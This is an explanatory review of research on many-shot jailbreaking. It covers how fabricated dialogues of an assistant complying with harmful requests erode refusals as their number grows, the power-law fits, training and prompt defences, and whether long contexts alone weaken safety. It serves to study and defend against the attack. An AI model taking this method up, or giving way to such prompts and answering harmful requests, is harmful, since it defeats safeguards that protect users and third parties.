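# Many-shot jailbreaking and whether long contexts erode safety training

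## What is many-shot jailbreaking, and what did the 2024 study find?

Many-shot jailbreaking is a method of getting a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. An attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges, often hundreds of them, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the request they want answered at the end. The model usually still refuses after a handful of examples but tends to answer after enough of them. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) named the method and measured how its success grows with the number of examples. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which released the paper in April 2024. It later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

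### Background

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred tokens make roughly 75 words, according to UVA RC's *Terminology*, a University of Virginia glossary. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to working memory, as distinct from the far larger body of text the model was trained on.

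At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By early 2024, the largest held 10 million, enough for several novels or a whole codebase. Most current Claude models take 1 million. Before this growth, most models could not fit a prompt with hundreds of worked examples.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. According to Anthropic's documentation, a model at this stage is not especially good at answering questions or following instructions, so developers refine it with supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding the answers that people or other models prefer). Safety training is the part of this refinement that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. All of this training changes the model's weights,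 the numbers that determine its output, and the weights stay fixed once the model is in use.

A model can still pick up something new from its prompt. If the prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends on an English word, the model will supply the French. This is called in-context learning, and each example in the prompt is called a shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the idea famous. Its "few-shot" tests used as many examples as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100. After context windows grew, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested hundreds or thousands of examples and found significant further gains on a wide range of ordinary tasks.

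Researchers knew before 2024 that the same trick works against refusals. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave models between 1 and 20 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 such requests, GPT-4 answered none after one example, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. Vicuna, a small open model, went from 1% with no examples to 87% with ten. The small open models could not be tested with many more examples because their context windows of 4,096 tokens held at most 15, and Llama 2 could fit only 10.

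### What the team tested

Anil and colleagues extended this from tens of examples to hundreds. They used an internal model without harmlessness training to write the examples, and ran three kinds of tests.

- **Malicious requests.** These were questions that break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.
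- **Malevolent personality questions.** These were yes/no questions from an earlier Anthropic collection, which probe for traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism.
- **Insults.** Here the questions were harmless (one asked about Cantonese opera) and the examples showed an assistant replying with abuse.

The team used Claude 2.0 to classify each reply to a malicious request as a refusal or a potentially harmful answer. Its classifications matched about 98% of 2,000 human-assigned labels. The team kept the final questions the same at every number of shots, so easier questions in the longer prompts could not explain a rise in the success rate.

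The table gives the share of malicious requests that Claude 2.0 answered, as Anil and colleagues reported it.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

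According to the paper's summary, the attack does not work at all on Claude 2.0 with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. That roughly describes the trend, but results varied widely between tests. Insults were much easier to elicit than anything in the table. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after around 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. The attack was least effective for violent requests, and at 205 shots the model still refused about six in ten.

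The longest prompts in the malicious-request test ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the team saw no plateau in the harmful response rate up to that length. But the discrimination column rises only three points between 128 and 205 shots, so that curve may have been starting to flatten, though it's hard to tell from one pair of numbers.

To compare developers, the team ran only the personality questions on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. About 128 shots were enough for all five to give the malevolent answer nearly every time. This claim is least certain for Llama 2, because its 4,096-token window limited the number of examples. More importantly, answering "yes" to a question about being a psychopath is very different from writing usable instructions for a crime. The result shows that models from several companies adopt a pattern of bad answers from their context, but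 not how often GPT-4, for example, would have answered the malicious requests.

The examples did not have to match the topic of the final request if they were varied enough. The team tested this with requests about deception. Examples taken only from the discrimination category failed to produce answers, while examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. In most of the other categories, varied examples were less effective when they left out the topic of the request, but the success rate still rose steadily as the team added more. The model seems to pick up something broader than the subject matter, perhaps that the assistant answers whatever it gets, and it needs a spread of cases to do so. The narrow prompts contained just as many examples as the varied ones, which suggests that the effect depended partly on the content of the examples.

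A separate part of the team repeated the main experiment with its own code, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 answered 31% of them, compared with 2% for the best earlier method that HarmBench's makers had tried on this model. Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial replication, which seems fair, since the code and some design choices were different but the work was done within the same team. Success also depends heavily on the model. Wei and colleagues had already reached 65% on HarmBench with GPT-4, using just 20 examples. The two experiments used different examples and judges, so their results are only roughly comparable, but Claude 2.0 was clearly one of the harder models to jailbreak at the time.

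### The power law

As the number of shots increases, success rates stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. In the table, the rate is still near zero at 8 shots, so a reader who saw only that row might conclude that the examples had no effect on the model.

The team also computed the probability P that the model, after reading n examples, would give one specific harmful answer, word for word, to a harmful request. They averaged −log P over many requests and many selections of examples to get the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is lower when the answer is more probable. If P is 1 in 1,000, the NLL is about 6.9; if P is one half, it is about 0.7; and if the answer is certain, it is 0. The NLL falls measurably when P rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a change that a count of successful attacks would almost certainly miss.

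For a yes/no question, the answer is a single word, so the NLL translates directly into how often the model gives it. The NLL of a long written answer adds up over all its tokens, so it is high even for a model that would readily comply, because any one exact wording is very improbable. On the malicious requests, where the values run to several hundred, the useful information is how the NLL falls as examples accumulate.

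It falls in a regular way. On all three sorts of test the team found that the NLL follows a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, or examples in the prompt. After one example the NLL is C + K, so a large intercept C means the model starts out unlikely to give the harmful answer. The exponent α determines how fast the NLL falls as examples are added. K is the level that the NLL approaches but cannot fall below, however many examples the prompt contains. When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot. When K is above zero, the line flattens out as n grows.

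In a made-up example where the harmful answer is a single word and C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, every fourfold increase in the number of shots halves the NLL. It falls from 4 after 1 shot (a probability of about 2%) to 2 after 4 shots (14%), 1 after 16 (37%) and 0.25 after 256 (78%). The probability rises gradually, with no threshold at which the refusal breaks, and it keeps approaching 100% until the context window is full. If K were 0.5, the probability could never pass 61%.

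This is why the three parameters matter for safety. Given a fit to short prompts, a developer can forecast roughly how long a prompt would have to be before the attack works, without building it. A defence that only raises C buys a delay, while one that brings α close to zero, or lifts K, would change where the curve ends up. (In the team's experiments, further safety training mostly did the former.)

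The formula is an approximation. With no examples, n is zero and the expression diverges, although the model still has some nonzero probability of giving a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues also tried replacing n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted parameter. This version stays finite at zero and matched their data better at small n, though they acknowledge that the extra parameter alone might explain the improvement.

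The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target answers also fell as a power law in the number of shots on tasks unrelated to harm. The researchers tested this by giving the base model for Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six standard question sets, on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense. They took the result as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning, which would also fit their finding that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were often more susceptible.

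The paper has no error bars. The team said that, for a fixed computing budget, showing the same trend on many datasets was worth more than measuring it precisely on one. They also kept the code and data private, and much of the work depended on unreleased models, so outsiders can test the general claim on other models but cannot rerun the original experiments.

### Publication and limits

In the blog post accompanying *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic explained why it had published a working attack. It wanted the problem fixed soon and thought this would happen faster if more researchers knew about it. It had already shared the details in confidence with academics and competing developers, and hoped to encourage this kind of sharing. It also thought someone else would probably discover the attack soon, because it was so simple and short versions had already been published. Finally,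 it judged that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks but that later ones might, so this was a good time to work on the problem. The likelihood of rediscovery seems the most persuasive reason for anyone worried about the disclosure, since Wei and colleagues had published the short version six months earlier. Anthropic added that it had put some mitigations in place on its own systems.

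The basic attack also required access through an API, the interface that software developers use to send text to a model directly. Ordinary chatbot users could not carry it out, because products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let them insert an invented dialogue history.

The larger limitation is that all five models date from 2023, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would comply. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on later models as a baseline for the defence they proposed in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. With 256 shots and no defence, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, and both rates had risen with the number of shots. These rates are much lower than most of those for Claude 2.0, but the two studies used different requests and judges, and these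 two models are no longer new either. The attack succeeded more often on small open models. Its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. On Llama-3.1-8B it reached 63.5% at 64 shots, and longer prompts did not raise it further.

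## Why does it work, and can training remove it?

The claim that language models are open to many-shot jailbreaking "by design" can mean that the attack works through in-context learning, an ability that developers want their models to have. The evidence for this is fairly good. It can also mean that no safety training could ever remove the vulnerability. This is a much stronger claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. A mathematical proof supports it but rests on assumptions that may not hold, and in one experiment a modest amount of training worked surprisingly well.

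### The link to in-context learning

Anil and colleagues based the first claim mainly on the finding that harmful answers and ordinary tasks both follow a power law. If the same mechanism produces both, a developer who disables many-shot jailbreaking will probably damage in-context learning too. The team also suggested what that mechanism might be. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, contain small circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. The team analysed a simplified mathematical model of these circuits and found two mechanisms that would each produce a power law, but did not check whether either operates in a real model.

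The shared curve is only modest evidence, because power laws are common in machine learning and two processes can each follow one without having much else in common. The team's finding that the examples had to be varied is arguably stronger evidence, as we would expect this if the model were inferring a general rule from the examples.

The team also compared five Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to each. The larger models tended to need fewer examples because their exponents were larger. Larger models are generally better at in-context learning, so this fits the idea that the attack depends on it. That would be bad for safety, because the vulnerability would grow along with a skill that developers are trying to improve. But the finding comes from a single model family, the team identified the models only by labels from "tiny"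 to "huge", and they reported the pattern for "many tasks", not all of them. Outsiders can't use it to work out how much more vulnerable a model ten times larger would be.

### What safety training changed

To find out whether more of the usual training would help, the team refitted the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept C, so the model became less likely to give a harmful answer after few or no examples. Neither lowered the exponent α. (One figure caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but this looks like a slip, since the same sentence gives the result as a lower chance of harmful behaviour.)

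They next trained against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they built a dataset of harmless replies to attacks of up to ten shots, then tested the model on attacks of up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through this stage and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten shots. Whenever an attack worked, a preference model (a second model that scores replies) penalised the reply. Both methods again raised C and left α roughly unchanged, and the floor K also changed little.

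Supervised training did teach the model to give harmless answers without examples, so adding more examples of good behavior to the prompt eventually made no difference. But adding examples of bad behavior still moved the model away from those answers at nearly the same rate as before.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that K is zero and the model complies once the NLL falls to 1, which is a probability of about 37% for a one-word answer. The number of shots needed is then C^(1/α), so it depends heavily on the exponent α.

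| Intercept C | Exponent α | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

Doubling C means the attack must be four times as long to succeed, while halving α means it must be 64 times as long. Getting that 64-fold increase from C alone would require multiplying C by eight. If K were above 1, the NLL could never fall to 1, so the attack would fail at any length.

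Whether a delay is enough depends on the context window. The examples in the longest malicious-request prompts averaged about 340 tokens, so 256 of them would take up just under 90,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a 1-million-token window. A prompt with 4,096 such examples would not fit. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for a deployed model with a fixed window, but they doubt it will work in the long term. They also leave open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of training would do better.

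### Examples as evidence

One explanation for why training moves C and leaves α alone treats the model as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a belief about what kind of text it is dealing with and updates it with each new piece of evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model's output is a blend of two characters, an assistant that refuses and one that complies, with starting odds of one to a million on the complying one. Suppose also that each example of compliance is four times as probable if the complying assistant is speaking. Each example then multiplies the odds by four, so after ten examples the odds are about even. If safety training made the complying assistant a thousand times less likely at the start, the attacker would need only five more examples.

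Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They write the model's output distribution as

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read any prompt. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and they assume that P₋ scores no better than some negative number γ on average. They then prove that some prompt will bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε above zero, and that this prompt needs only

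(1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. Here β is the least evidence that a sentence written by P₋ gives, on average, that P₋ wrote it and P₊ did not. Since w sits inside a logarithm, shrinking it a thousandfold adds only a fixed number of sentences. The proof also supplies a method for finding such prompts, which is to sample text from P₋ itself.

The theorem needs w to be above zero, which requires more than the tiny probability a language model gives almost any string of words. P₋ has to stay ill-behaved whatever the prompt contains, and its text has to remain distinguishable from that of P₊ however long the prompt grows. Training might leave a model with scattered bad outputs that don't add up to such a component, and then the theorem would not apply. The theorem also assumes that the weights stay fixed while the model is in use, which is true of ordinary deployed models. The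 prompt that the theorem guarantees exists may be longer than the context window, and Wolf and colleagues mention limits on prompt length as a possible guardrail.

They tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. There is no known way to extract the real components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. They then fed its text to the original model. From their fit, they predicted that the original model would switch to bad behaviour after about three sentences, and it did so at around that length. Adding a standard prompt that encouraged good behaviour delayed the switch by about one sentence. The test measured agreeableness, though, which is very different from refusing to help with a crime.

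They also noticed that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version that had only been pretrained. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. In the formula, the second change would offset some of the benefit of a smaller w.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, examined more directly what training changes. Their formula, an alternative to the power law, separates a model's prior (the probability it assigns to each kind of task before seeing any examples) from its knowledge of each task. They trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences from five random generators, then tried to suppress four of the five with further training. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, so examples in the prompt could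 bring the unwanted patterns back. Larger amounts suppressed the model's ability to pick up those patterns from examples, and bigger models needed more fine-tuning. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs changed the model's knowledge more, but it also damaged the wanted pattern.

In these toy models, enough fine-tuning could remove the effect, but the largest runs used as much data as pretraining. Real safety training uses far less data relative to pretraining, and Arora and colleagues think this may be why it falls short. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning had lowered the prior on unsafe behaviour but had not prevented many-shot jailbreaking. This is much the same result as a higher C with an unchanged α, found by a different team in an open model.

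Their formula also forecast well. Given only the first 5% of each learning curve from the toy models before any suppression, it predicted the rest with an average error of about 5%, compared with 6% for the power law. But across seven real Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, it fitted about as well as three rival formulas, including the original power law. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

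There is also a mismatch between the simple theory and the data. If every example multiplied the odds by the same amount, a model would go from refusing to near-certain compliance within a few examples of the tipping point. Anil and colleagues saw a much slower change, spread over hundreds of shots. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, dealt with this by letting each new example count for less than the one before:

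log odds = b + g·n^s

Here n is the number of shots, b is the starting log odds of the behaviour (negative if training has suppressed it), g is the strength of the evidence, and s is a number below 1. The behaviour becomes more likely than not once the log odds pass zero, at n = (−b/g)^(1/s).

They fitted this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to five sets of yes/no personality questions, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The predicted tipping points matched the observed ones closely, with a correlation of 0.97. However, they added the discount s as a correction because earlier work had found power laws, so the fit is weaker support for the Bayesian idea than it first appears. The model also covers only choices between two options, and it is unclear whether it would work as well for long written answers.

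As a possible remedy, Wolf and colleagues had recommended controlling a model while it runs, using methods such as activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations. In their experiment, Bigelow and colleagues steered their model towards and away from each personality, and found that over a moderate range this only shifted b. If that holds generally, steering has the same weakness as ordinary safety training, because an attacker can offset the shift with more examples.

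### A flatter slope in Llama

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The two fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply, ordinary conversations, and a few number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. The slope of the NLL curve flattened on all four of their test sets, and on three it became nearly zero or slightly positive.

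Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's actual replies. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, the original model replied appropriately only 3% or 4% of the time, depending on which of two AI judges marked the replies. The fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time. On the three sets of harmful requests, the original model replied appropriately 54% to 79% of the time, and the fine-tuned model at least 96% of the time.

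This is the best evidence that training can change more than the intercept. The two set-ups differed in several ways, however.

| | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training directed at the attack | Supervised and reinforcement learning | Supervised only |
| Shots in training attacks | Up to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Shots in test attacks | Up to about 30 | Up to 48 |
| Exponent afterwards | Largely unchanged | Near zero or positive on three of four test sets |

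Ackerman and Panickssery credit the variety of their training data. Half of their training attacks did without the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, as an attacker would have to if the company running the model stripped those markers out. They report that without these examples the model did not generalise beyond its training set.

The number of shots may matter more. The Claude models were trained on attacks of up to ten shots and then tested on attacks three times as long. The Llama model was never tested on attacks longer than those it had trained on, so it may have learned only to resist attacks of familiar length. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope could turn downward again at higher numbers of shots. They think this unlikely, partly because the original study found no change of slope into the hundreds of shots, but the models in that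 study had not had this training.

On the fourth test set, a collection of harmful requests, the slope stayed negative even after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the model would start to comply with these requests at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They say this is four times the model's context window, which they put at 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 models accept 128,000, so an attack of that length would fit. Training on attacks of up to 65 shots and testing at several hundred would do much to settle the disagreement.

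The fine-tuned model also kept its ability to learn from examples, at least on the one task tested. It did as well as the original model at turning strings of ones and zeros into strings of "odds" and "evens" without instructions. This is evidence that a developer can suppress the attack without harming in-context learning in general, but the test was easy because the task is quite close to the number puzzles in the training mix. Scores on a standard conversation benchmark barely changed, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before. The main drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where the AI judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

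### Defences outside the weights

A developer can also add text to the prompt instead of changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences against 205-shot attacks from the deception category, which succeeded 61% of the time in this test without a defence. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%, while adding a written warning about jailbreaking before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

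The gap makes some sense on the Bayesian account. A few refusals add only a little evidence against the many examples of compliance, whereas a warning may change how the model interprets all 205 examples at once. The warning worked about as well against shorter attacks, but the team did not establish how it affects performance on legitimate tasks, many of which also involve long prompts full of examples.

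In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, removing the turn markers alone also stopped nearly all the jailbreaks on the three sets of harmful requests, though the model still insulted users more than half the time. They suspect this worked partly because the small model had trouble following a conversation without its usual markers. If so, a more capable model would benefit less.

All of these training experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would respond. Success rates against current products would also be hard to interpret, because the products have other protections. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which implies that at least some of the protection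 is outside the weights. A many-shot attack on Fable could therefore fail in one of those areas even if training had not lowered the exponent.

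## Does length alone weaken refusals?

A prompt with 256 examples is also far longer than one with five, so a many-shot attack could work because the model copies the behaviour in the examples, or because safety training is less effective in very long prompts, whatever they contain. Developers can screen for prompts full of suspicious dialogue if the examples are responsible, but if length is the cause, a long legal document or coding session could weaken refusals even when nobody is attacking the model.

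Anil and colleagues had some evidence that the examples matter and not just the prompt's length, since narrow sets of examples failed where equally large but varied sets succeeded. Later researchers tested length more directly with padding, filler text that lengthens a prompt without showing the model any behaviour to copy. In their experiments, some models refused less as the prompt grew, some didn't change, and some refused more.

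### The case for length

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that prompt length matters more than anything about the examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, they built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, with each set filling 128,000 tokens.

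The clearest result came from Qwen2.5-7B. With 128 examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when the examples filled 128,000 tokens, 4% when they filled about 32,000, and 2% when they filled about 8,000. The number of examples clearly wasn't decisive here, but length alone may not explain the difference, because longer examples also contain more harmful text.

The topic of the examples made little difference either. Mixing topics brought no consistent advantage, unlike in the original study. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with ordinary questions and answers, essays, or meaningless placeholder text, the harmless text often worked as well as the harmful examples, and in the Llama models it often worked better.

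The success rate typically peaked in short prompts, fell as the prompt grew, and in some models rose again near the maximum length. In-context learning normally improves with more examples, so Kim and colleagues concluded that many-shot jailbreaking also exploits something else, probably a weakness in how models process long contexts.

### Problems with that conclusion

Most of these runs, including the comparisons between harmful and harmless filler, opened with an adversarial instruction to ignore safety rules. With the more aggressive of the two versions of this instruction, Qwen2.5-7B answered 97% of the requests before it had seen any examples and none after 64 examples. The instruction seems to have caused much of the early peak and then lost influence as more text followed it.

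Instructions do seem to fade in this way. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (*Persistent Personas?*, 2025) told seven models to play fictional characters and kept ordinary dialogues going for more than 100 rounds, up to 110,000 tokens. At the start, the models in character answered more unsafe requests than the same models without a character. As the dialogues went on, they drifted back towards their normal behaviour and refused more. Here the long context made the models safer, because it weakened an instruction that had made them refuse less.

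Kim and colleagues also ran the harmful examples with a neutral instruction. The early peak disappeared, and the models resisted almost completely until the prompt was close to its maximum length.

| Model (neutral instruction, harmful examples) | Success at about 64,000 tokens | Success at about 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 22% |
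| Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% |

Some of these models do behave differently near 128,000 tokens. But the prompts in this table were full of harmful examples, so we can't tell from the figures whether length or content was responsible. Testing harmless filler with a neutral instruction would settle this, but the paper has no such comparison.

Even with the adversarial instruction, content affected success rates at full length. On Llama-3.1-70B, harmful examples succeeded 85% of the time and ordinary questions and answers 33%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 87% and 71%. Meaningless prose succeeded more often than harmful examples on the Llama model and far less often on the Qwen one. In an additional test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 varied harmful examples succeeded 31% of the time, while one example repeated 512 times succeeded at most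 3% of the time, whether or not it was harmful. These rates should be much closer together if length accounted for nearly all of the effect.

The team also tested a pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any fine-tuning. It became more compliant as harmful examples accumulated and was largely unaffected by harmless ones, as expected from in-context learning. The puzzling behaviour appeared only in the fine-tuned version, so it may come more from fine-tuning than from long contexts.

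Part of the disagreement with the original study comes from measurement. Anil and colleagues mainly fitted curves to the NLL, while Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues found that the NLL fell steadily while the success rate stayed near zero, and they argued against relying on the NLL for this reason. But the NLL can fall a long way before the first attack succeeds. They are right, though, that the NLL tends to fall in longer contexts generally, so a falling curve doesn't prove that the examples caused it.

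The study's own measure also has a weakness, because GPT-4o judged each reply mainly by whether the tested model had refused or agreed. A reply that agrees and then turns into nonsense could count as a successful attack, and nonsense is more likely near the limit of a model's context window.

### When ability falls too

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured both refusals and ability on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and similar harmless ones. In each task, a model carries out multiple steps with simulated tools such as a search engine or a social media account. The team chose the easiest versions, which spell out the steps, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The table shows the results when the padding was random tokens placed after the task description.

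| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% (final figure unclear) | Fell to zero |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high, up to 150,000 tokens | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit of its window | Fell by 10 percentage points |

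The paper gives inconsistent refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast with 200,000 tokens of padding. The rate is about 10% in the abstract, but the results section describes it as half the original, which would be about 40%. Refusals fell substantially by either figure.

A model has to complete a harmful task, not just accept it, to do any damage. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes 90% of the rest completes 18% overall. If padding cuts its refusals to 10% but also cuts its completion rate on accepted tasks to 5%, it completes only 4.5% overall. Grok 4 Fast couldn't do even the harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate doesn't mean that it caused more harm. A later model that kept its abilities at that length but stopped refusing would be much more worrying.

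A rise in refusals is just as hard to interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and a confused model may decline to continue. They also accessed three of the four models through a third-party service and could not rule out that the providers' safety filters affected the results.

The loss of ability is easier to explain, since length alone can hurt performance on ordinary problems. In one controlled test, *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) lengthened a prompt by repeating the high-quality worked example it contained. This added no misleading information, but with enough repetition, performance fell below the baseline.

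### Refusals in newer models

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing test with a control experiment in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They inserted each of 100 AdvBench requests, word for word, into text from books and gave it to 15 models with a neutral question and no examples of compliance. On average, the models responded safely 100% of the time with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000.

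Most of that small decline came from a few models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, and 14 of the 15 models were still at 91% or higher at 64,000 tokens. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 72% and then 55%. These results are probably the best evidence that a long, harmless context can weaken safety in a fairly recent model, and that it usually doesn't, at least up to 64,000 tokens. Many context windows are now far longer than that. Fu and colleagues treated a response as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful request, so a model that overlooked the request or answered it badly would count as safe.

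Book text might weaken safety through dilution, where the harmful part becomes a smaller share of what the model reads. *LongGuard* (2026) separated the effect of dilution from that of length in safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. When harmless filler stretched the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the classifiers' detection of unsafe content fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the unsafe text filled the same space, detection fell much less, from about 85% to 68%. Chat models may not behave like classifiers. If they do, dilution could help explain the Gemini 3 Flash result, but it would be a poor explanation for many-shot jailbreaking, where harmful text makes up nearly the whole prompt.

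A longer context can also make a model safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models up to 20 ordinary tool-using tasks, such as checking an account balance, before a harmful one. After 20 tasks, all seven acted safely more often than at the start, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 6% of harmful requests when they came first, 39% after one ordinary task and 58% after 20. Safety also improved on the AgentHarm benchmark, by an average of 23 points.

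This fits poorly with one of Kim and colleagues' explanations, that a long run of answered questions teaches a model to answer whatever comes next. When Sun and colleagues replaced the agents' past replies with short, agreeable messages, the agents still became safer. Some of that gain may have come from the agents simply doing less, because they also made fewer tool calls on legitimate tasks. But agents with a real history also became safer, and they kept nearly all of their ability. Sun and colleagues think ordinary tasks bring out a more careful "agent persona", though they haven't shown that this is the cause.

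### Long conversations with real users

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. In *Helping people when they need it most*, posted on 26 August 2025 after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company gave an example in which ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

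OpenAI's post is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, since OpenAI can observe far more long conversations than any outside researcher and had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault. It is weak evidence about the cause because it gives no failure rates, no conversation lengths and no comparison with long conversations about harmless subjects. Factors other than length could explain the failures. By the hundredth message, a distressed user may have pushed back repeatedly, reframed the question or drawn the model into a particular tone, and the model's own earlier replies are still in the context.

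The subject of the conversation seems to matter as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the internal activations of three open models to measure how far each drifted from its usual assistant persona. In long conversations, drift was most common when the subject was therapy or philosophy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models by having each talk to a copy of itself that played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, but only 15% to 44% of 51st replies were. The replies kept getting worse even when a classifier rated the user's messages as increasingly safe, which suggests that earlier requests and concessions were influencing the model. The study used only two harmful goals and had no equally long harmless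 conversation for comparison, so it can't show how much of the decline, if any, was due to length.

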